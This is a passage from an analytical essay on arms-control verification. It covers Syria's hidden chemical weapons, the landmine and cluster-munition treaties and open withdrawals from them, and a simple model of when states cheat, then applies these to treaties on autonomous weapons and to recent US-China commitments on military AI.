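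In April 2017 sarin killed more than eighty people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Days later, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack, and Russia then ended their mandate with a Security Council veto. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare any chemical weapons it still had. Syria didn't, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

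Physical proof came only after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over documents, and in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several locations. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the total at more than 70 and calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The head of the OPCW said the old regime had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

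Russia's delegate to the Security Council objected that the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame too quickly. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but inspectors had been reporting gaps in the declaration for a decade before the new government took power.

Syria is probably a clearer case of insincere signing than the Soviet Union, because its false declaration came within weeks of joining. Either Syria made the Ghouta-type rockets before then and somebody left them out of the declaration, or it made them afterwards and was producing weapons it had just renounced. A government at war is much less likely to honestly lose track of 70 munitions at several sites than of a few bombs.

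Nobody knows yet how much Syria hid. It declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. Before the May discoveries, inspectors had visited just over 20 of these and thought that at least four should have been declared. If the same share held for the rest, Syria would have left out about 20 sites. But inspectors didn't choose the sites at random, so the true number could be quite different.

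In January 2026 the OPCW was looking into 75 undeclared cylinders that had disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria's new government reported them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Under Assad, an inspector would have assumed the worst, and even now it is hard to be sure what happened.

Cooperation has brought results since then. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained its vote in July. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026), written for the state news agency, reports that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October.

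Inspections limited the weapons an insincere government could keep, though they didn't stop it from joining a treaty. Syria gave up most of its arsenal, and inspectors doubted its declaration within about a year. The Soviet Union gave up nothing, and its programme grew for more than a decade before outsiders had good evidence of it. In both cases the expected penalty, pL in the earlier calculation, was too small to deter cheating. The Soviet Union faced only a small chance of detection, p. Syria's chance of detection was high, but Russia's veto kept the loss, L, low.

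Inspectors still have trouble finding very small programmes, since making a few grams of poison doesn't require a large factory. In 2017 Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision. The next year, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. A small targeting network could be similarly hard to find because it doesn't need a large data centre.

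### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine convention of 1997 and the cluster munition convention of 2008 ban members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. Neither treaty has permanent inspectors. Members report every year on their own stocks and can ask each other for explanations. The landmine convention also allows them to send a fact-finding mission, but they have never sent one.

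Outside researchers do much of the checking. They work with the campaigns behind the landmine and cluster munition treaties and publish annual reports on every country, using evidence from hospitals, journalists and deminers. A mine or an unexploded bomblet stays in the ground and often has factory markings, so investigators can identify the weapon years later. Proving who used it is harder, especially if both sides in a war had the same type.

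Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have largely complied, as far as anyone can tell. They have destroyed more than 55 million landmines. Belarus, Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stocks, but were open about it. The clearest breach was in Yemen, which admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines in 2011. In 2023 Human Rights Watch published evidence that Ukrainian forces had scattered mines around the city of Izium while Russia occupied it.

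The cluster munition convention has an even better record, with no confirmed use by a member since it took effect in 2010. The screening effect explains part of this. Most of the about 111 states that have joined had little use for the weapons, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Wan and colleagues note that Russia and Ukraine, neither a member, have both used cluster munitions openly. But screening can't explain everything, because Britain and Germany each destroyed tens of millions of bomblets, and Britain had used such weapons in Iraq as recently as 2003.

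Evidence about stockpiles is weaker than evidence about use, because a crate of mines in a military warehouse is easier to hide than a mine that explodes under a farmer. Without inspectors, outsiders mostly have to trust what members say about their stocks.

### Why some members left openly

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. Withdrawals from the landmine convention then took effect for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

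These governments could have stayed in the treaty and secretly built up stocks. They resemble Country C in the previous section, which complied until a neighbour invaded, except that they withdrew openly and before any invasion. Finland joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, so it had complied with a rule that it later found too demanding.

Secret mines would have been much less useful, because a minefield on the border can discourage an invasion only if the enemy expects it to be there. The Soviet Union faced the same problem with its biological weapons. Zilinskas points out that hiding them kept open the chance of surprise but gave up any deterrent effect.

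Secrecy would also have been difficult. An army has to buy mines by the hundred thousand and train conscripts to lay them, and all five countries have a free press and a parliament that approves the defence budget. Leaving, by contrast, was legal and required only six months' notice. The Baltic states and Poland announced their plans together in March 2025, so no single government had to take all the criticism. Russia had never promised to give up mines, so leaving put no Russian commitment at risk.

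In the earlier calculation, Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the burden of complying greater than the benefit of membership, so these states had to either cheat or leave. Leaving is the better choice for an open society whose weapon works best when everyone knows about it, because p, the probability that cheating is detected, is high.

Ukraine couldn't leave the landmine convention while it was at war, because the treaty doesn't let a withdrawal take effect during a conflict involving the departing state. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead. Several members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this. The wartime rule was meant to hold states to their promises, but it left Ukraine to choose between complying and openly breaking the treaty.

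Open withdrawal weakens a treaty, and other members may follow, but it also gives them warning. Finland's neighbours knew six months in advance that it might lay mines, whereas the Soviet Union's neighbours did not learn about its biological weapons for more than fourteen years.

### Which conditions went with cheating

The table compares the cases. The ratings are judgements.

| Case | Ease of hiding a breach | Military value | Civilian cover | Outside monitors | Result |
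|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | High | Disputed in Moscow | Strong | None with access | Large secret programme |
| Chemical weapons, Syria | Moderate | High for a regime at war | Some | Inspectors and laboratories | Most weapons destroyed, some hidden |
| Landmines | High for stocks, low for use | Rose sharply after 2022 | None | Researchers, hospitals, deminers | Few known breaches, then open withdrawals |
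| Cluster munitions | High for stocks, low for use | High for a few members | None | Researchers, hospitals, deminers | No confirmed use by members, one withdrawal |

Military value alone doesn't predict secret cheating. Finland wanted mines badly enough to leave a treaty, but there is no sign that it cheated before leaving. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale with a weapon that some of its own officers thought pointless. Secrecy and civilian cover fit the pattern better, but both governments that ran large secret programmes were also dictatorships, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

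Most of the conditions behind the Soviet biological weapons programme also apply to military AI. A ban on owning autonomous weapons would be easy to break in secret, because their software looks like civilian software and outside monitors cannot see it. The military value of these weapons is probably less disputed than that of biological weapons was, since armies already use AI guidance in combat. The Soviet programme had dozens of facilities and thousands of staff, yet nobody exposed its full scale until Pasechnik defected. Secret work on targeting software would take fewer people and might stay hidden for longer.

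States also seem less likely to withdraw openly from a treaty on autonomous weapons than they were with mines. A state can display its drones to deter an enemy and not disclose that they can attack without an operator. The drones themselves provide much of the deterrent effect, so the state has less reason to leave the treaty to advertise their autonomy.

Rules on use are closer to the landmine convention, because attacks leave wreckage and witnesses. But while a landmine can be recognized as a banned weapon, a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or software chose the target. Independent researchers would need something like the sealed recordings that Gubrud and Altmann propose before they could monitor autonomous weapons the way they monitor landmines.

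These comparisons depend on cheating that somebody discovered. South Africa secretly worked on biological weapons in the 1980s while a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the details came out only after apartheid ended. The Soviet, South African and Syrian cases all became public through defectors or a change of government. A stable dictatorship that kept its scientists from leaving might have cheated just as much without appearing in the record.

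The Soviet case gives a very rough idea of how many secret programmes could remain undiscovered. One exposure in fourteen and a half years corresponds to about a 7 percent chance of exposure a year. At that rate, about 35 percent of such programmes would still be secret after the same length of time, and 12 percent after thirty years. But a single case is compatible with yearly rates from about 0.2 to 25 percent, so the real share still secret could be close to zero or close to all of them.

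## Agreements designed to work with little verification

Some cheating will stay hidden whatever inspectors do, so negotiators can also look for rules that states would keep anyway. In the earlier calculation, a state that has joined a treaty complies when

c < pL,

where c is what it loses by complying, p is the chance that the others catch it cheating, and L is what it then loses. If p is stuck at 0.1 and L is 10, the treaty can only demand sacrifices worth less than 1. Negotiators who can't send in inspectors can still ask for less, choose a rule about conduct that outsiders will see anyway, or find some way to make L bigger.

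Less demanding agreements work as long as the weapon is of little use. Germany recalled its sawback bayonet during the First World War without any treaty, as Lamberth and Scharre mention, presumably because an ordinary bayonet worked just as well. Such agreements fail when the weapon turns out to matter, as mines did for Finland after 2022.

Even when everyone can see what a country does, a rule fails if its wording doesn't cover that conduct. Before 1914 the great powers had outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany technically stayed within the rules at Ypres in 1915 when it released chlorine from canisters in full view of the enemy.

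Reciprocity raises L, because a cheat must expect the same in return. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities, and Lamberth and Scharre write that Hitler held back because he feared retaliation, not because of the law. Germany showed Warsaw no such restraint, and Poland had no way to bomb Berlin. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler abandoned his restraint and launched the Blitz. Reciprocity therefore fails when the victim can't retaliate, and an accident can also end it.

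It fails, too, when detection is slow. Let h be what each side gains per year from mutual restraint, g the extra that a cheat gains per year, and D the number of years before the victim notices and restraint ends. If next year is worth a fraction δ of this year, cheating doesn't pay as long as

g ÷ h < δᴰ ÷ (1 − δᴰ).

If δ is 0.95 and detection takes one year, the right-hand side is 19, so even a large temptation isn't enough to make cheating worthwhile. If detection takes five years, the right-hand side falls to 3.4. It falls to about 0.9 if detection takes fourteen and a half years, the time between the Biological Weapons Convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection.

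The remaining source of L is pressure from a government's own public and concern for its reputation abroad, which also fails if nobody hears about the breach. James Morrow's study of wars also found that courts and parliaments can keep a democracy to the laws of war for a while after its enemy has broken them, but he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

### Banning a use instead of a weapon

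An honest state gives up less under a ban on use than under a ban on possession, because its army can keep drones with an autonomous mode and switch the mode on if an enemy does so first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans gas in war, worked much like this. Before ratifying it, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. They kept their gas, so they weren't relying on anyone's honesty, and in the Second World War the main European armies didn't use gas on each other in battle. Italy, which had also ratified the protocol, had used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had none to retaliate with.

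Violations involving drones are hard to detect. Doctors can recognise a gas attack within hours, but an autonomous drone attack can leave the same damage as a remotely controlled one. Fear of retaliation won't restrain an army that expects its enemy not to notice a violation, unless both sides keep something like the sealed engagement records that Gubrud and Altmann propose.

Lamberth and Scharre find that armies have generally obeyed complete bans better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Two enemies at war could both understand "no autonomous attacks on people". Under the CCW draft's "context-appropriate human judgement and control", however, each could believe that it was obeying the rule and the other was cheating.

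### Hotlines, notices and published rules

Other measures limit no weapons at all. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures, and their purpose is to stop states from misreading each other.

A hotline lets one state explain an accident to another. If Country A's uncrewed boat rams Country B's patrol ship because its software misread a buoy, A can explain before B's admirals decide what the collision meant. States accept hotlines readily because hotlines set no limits that a state could cheat on. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A could also lie about the cause of the collision, so B will want to know whether the boat's previous faults also happened near B's patrol ships.

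Lamberth and Scharre suggest an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies, which set rules for how their ships and aircraft behaved near each other. Crews could see a breach as it happened, and neither navy wanted a collision.

Governments in Europe have long notified each other of military exercises. Under the Vienna Document, they give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers if there are at least 13,000. A version for drones might require notice of any trial with more than 500 in the air at once. The notice would not cover the drones' software, but an unannounced trial would give other governments a reason to ask questions. Governments may be able to avoid these requirements by appearing to stay below the thresholds. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops,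 just under the threshold for observers, and NATO governments suspected that the real number was several times higher. An army could avoid a drone threshold even more easily, by splitting 2,000 drones into five trials of 400.

Governments could also publish their procedures for approving military AI. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describes this as a "relatively accessible" step for software that supports military decisions. It also suggests that states agree to put such software through the legal reviews that the 1977 protocol requires for new weapons. The reviews would then cover systems like Maven, which the CCW draft leaves out because they aren't weapons.

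Governments can publish their review procedures without revealing any code, and legislators and journalists can then hold their own government to them. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding, but lets the deputy secretary of defence waive that review in cases of urgent military need. A Chinese reader can learn from the directive who is responsible for the review and when it can be waived, but not how often it is waived. In a country without a free press or an independent parliament, the real procedure could be completely different from the published one.

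### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have tried several of these designs. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's version of the story adds that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

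Outsiders can't verify the promise by the United States and China not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, but it probably holds because both countries give up almost nothing by keeping it. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise would be harder to keep if a government feared that a first strike could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system from the 1980s that reportedly let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles if they lost contact with their leaders. Perimeter still relied on people to launch, but a government with the same fear and better software might leave that decision to AI.

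The promise is also narrow, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not necessarily the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that two months before Lima, at the REAIM summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a text that called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. China may have accepted the Lima promise because its wording was narrower, and may also have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington.

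In Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Washington in September, they established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Both commitments appear in a White House fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in the Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses a different name, and neither passage defines an incident.

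According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks on it, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026).

The most ambitious commitment is the least documented. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agreement covers "any military decisions", then "major military actions", then the launch of a "major military operation". Under the last wording, ten thousand drones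 could choose their own targets as long as a general had ordered the offensive, while the first would prohibit even one drone from doing so.

The Chinese account doesn't help to choose between these versions, because neither leader mentions military decisions in it. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump calls for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

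| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary | Any limit on software that informs the decision |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Published texts from both governments | Any limit on weapons |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Published texts from both governments | A definition of an incident |
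| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Chinese list of outcomes, as a plan | The memorandum, as of mid-November |
| Human involvement in military decisions or operations (November 2026) | Bessent's interview | A matching Chinese account and a settled scope |

Even a written version of Bessent's formula might change little. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where the authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation which found that Maven had probably relied on outdated data that listed the school as a military compound. Humans were involved in that strike, but they deferred to the software.

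### A treaty without the consensus rule

States that want binding rules could also negotiate them outside the CCW. In November 2006 another CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, this one on cluster munitions, and Norway invited willing governments to write one elsewhere. Wan and colleagues describe how this Oslo process differed from the CCW. Governments committed themselves to the goal before negotiating and set a two-year deadline. They could vote, so no government had a veto, and campaigners took part alongside them. They finished the text by May 2008.

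A similar group could restore provisions that the draft on autonomous weapons lost because of the consensus rule, such as the explicit prohibitions and the language on traceability. It could also add a duty to keep logs. Its members could test sealed records on one another's drones, since a leak among them would do less harm than one between rivals. They could do all this without abandoning the CCW, whose experts will be at work until 2028.

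The obvious objection is that the treaty would leave out the states whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and Israel voted in October 2026 against even calling for negotiations, and Ukraine and Russia are unlikely to limit drones while they are at war.

Wan and colleagues reply that standards spread, and that the cluster munition treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" even on countries that haven't joined it. They don't measure this effect, but some evidence supports the claim. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because of the political climate. But in 2023 the United States thought cluster shells were needed in Ukraine and sent them, despite the public misgivings of several allies. The stigma seems to have had an effect only while Washington could do without the weapon.

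Another weakness is that states with dangerous neighbours may leave or refuse to join. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty because of Russia, and Poland and Finland are unlikely to give up drones that keep working when Russia jams their radios. Pakistan could not count on a veto to block an Oslo-style treaty, so it would have to decide whether to sign without India. Trying to negotiate such a treaty would at least show how many of the 42 parties that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations meant it.

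### After a suspected breach

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous attacks, and Country B finds three wrecked attack drones beside a road where it was jamming every radio link. None of them has a modem. B suspects Country A of cheating.

B first asks A for an explanation. A replies that an officer entered the coordinates before launch, which would be legal and fits the wreckage just as well. B then demands the mission records. If the treaty doesn't require A to keep them, A may truthfully say it has none. If A does have them, it may refuse to share them because they show how its drones navigate under jamming, so B can't tell from a refusal whether A is guilty.

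So B publicly accuses A. How many governments it convinces depends on how likely they already thought it was that A was cheating. If drones without modems are three times as likely when A is cheating as when it isn't, a neutral government that thought cheating was 50 percent likely should now think it is 75 percent likely. A friend of A's that began at 20 percent should rise to only 43 percent. More wrecks of the same kind would add little, because the same innocent explanation covers all of them.

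Seventy-five percent confidence that A violated the treaty is enough for other governments to issue a stern statement. Sanctions are harder to secure because they also hurt the countries that impose them, and a government that wants to keep buying A's gas can cite the remaining doubt. B is left with suspending its own obligations or withdrawing. If it does either on evidence that others reject, it will appear to have wrecked the treaty, and it will actually have done so if A was innocent.

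The United States went through most of these steps over the INF Treaty. It raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. It penalised companies involved in making the missile in 2017, suspended its treaty obligations in February 2019 and withdrew that August. Russia insisted that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 short of the banned range, and displayed its canister to foreign military attachés, who couldn't determine the missile's range from that. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one, so that neither kind of test looked illegal by itself. NATO as a whole endorsed the American finding only in December 2018. The dispute concerned one type of missile,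 which American intelligence could watch in flight, whereas B has only three wrecks and some jamming logs as evidence.

### Whether a weak treaty is worse than none

Critics of arms control think that agreements like these do harm. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter and even holds back programmes that might violate their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore treaties when they become inconvenient. Keith Payne's foreword adds that officials in Washington are reluctant to act on breaches because they want to protect the arms control process. For drones, the worry is that an army that complies will remove the autonomous mode from its own drones, stop preparing for an enemy that has kept it, and then have to fight one.

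Soviet biological weapons are a fair example of a rival exploiting a weak treaty, but some of Dodge's other examples are less convincing. Dodge notes that the Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after the SALT I agreement of 1972, but that agreement limited launchers, and the United States had been first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Russia did violate New START before suspending it in 2023. But a central part of the violation was its refusal to admit inspectors, which American officials could hardly fail to notice, so the treaty did not give them a false sense of security.

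The critics also need to compare the treaty with what would have happened without it. Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, so with or without the treaty, the Soviet Union would have had them and the United States wouldn't. A rival that would cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons would presumably also build them if there were no ban. A treaty does extra damage only if it leads honest states to disarm or become less vigilant.

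How much a compliant state loses if its enemy cheats depends on the agreement's design. Under an unverified ban on possession, the compliant army gives up something that its enemy may have kept. Under a ban on use, it keeps its drones and can respond in kind, and hotlines and exercise notices don't require it to give up any weapons. The risk that a state will relax its defences after signing is harder to address, because it results from the state's own decisions. An army that expects remotely controlled drones can rely heavily on jamming, while one that expects autonomous drones also has to buy guns, nets and interceptors. A parliament looking for savings may see a signed treaty as a reason to cancel these defences.
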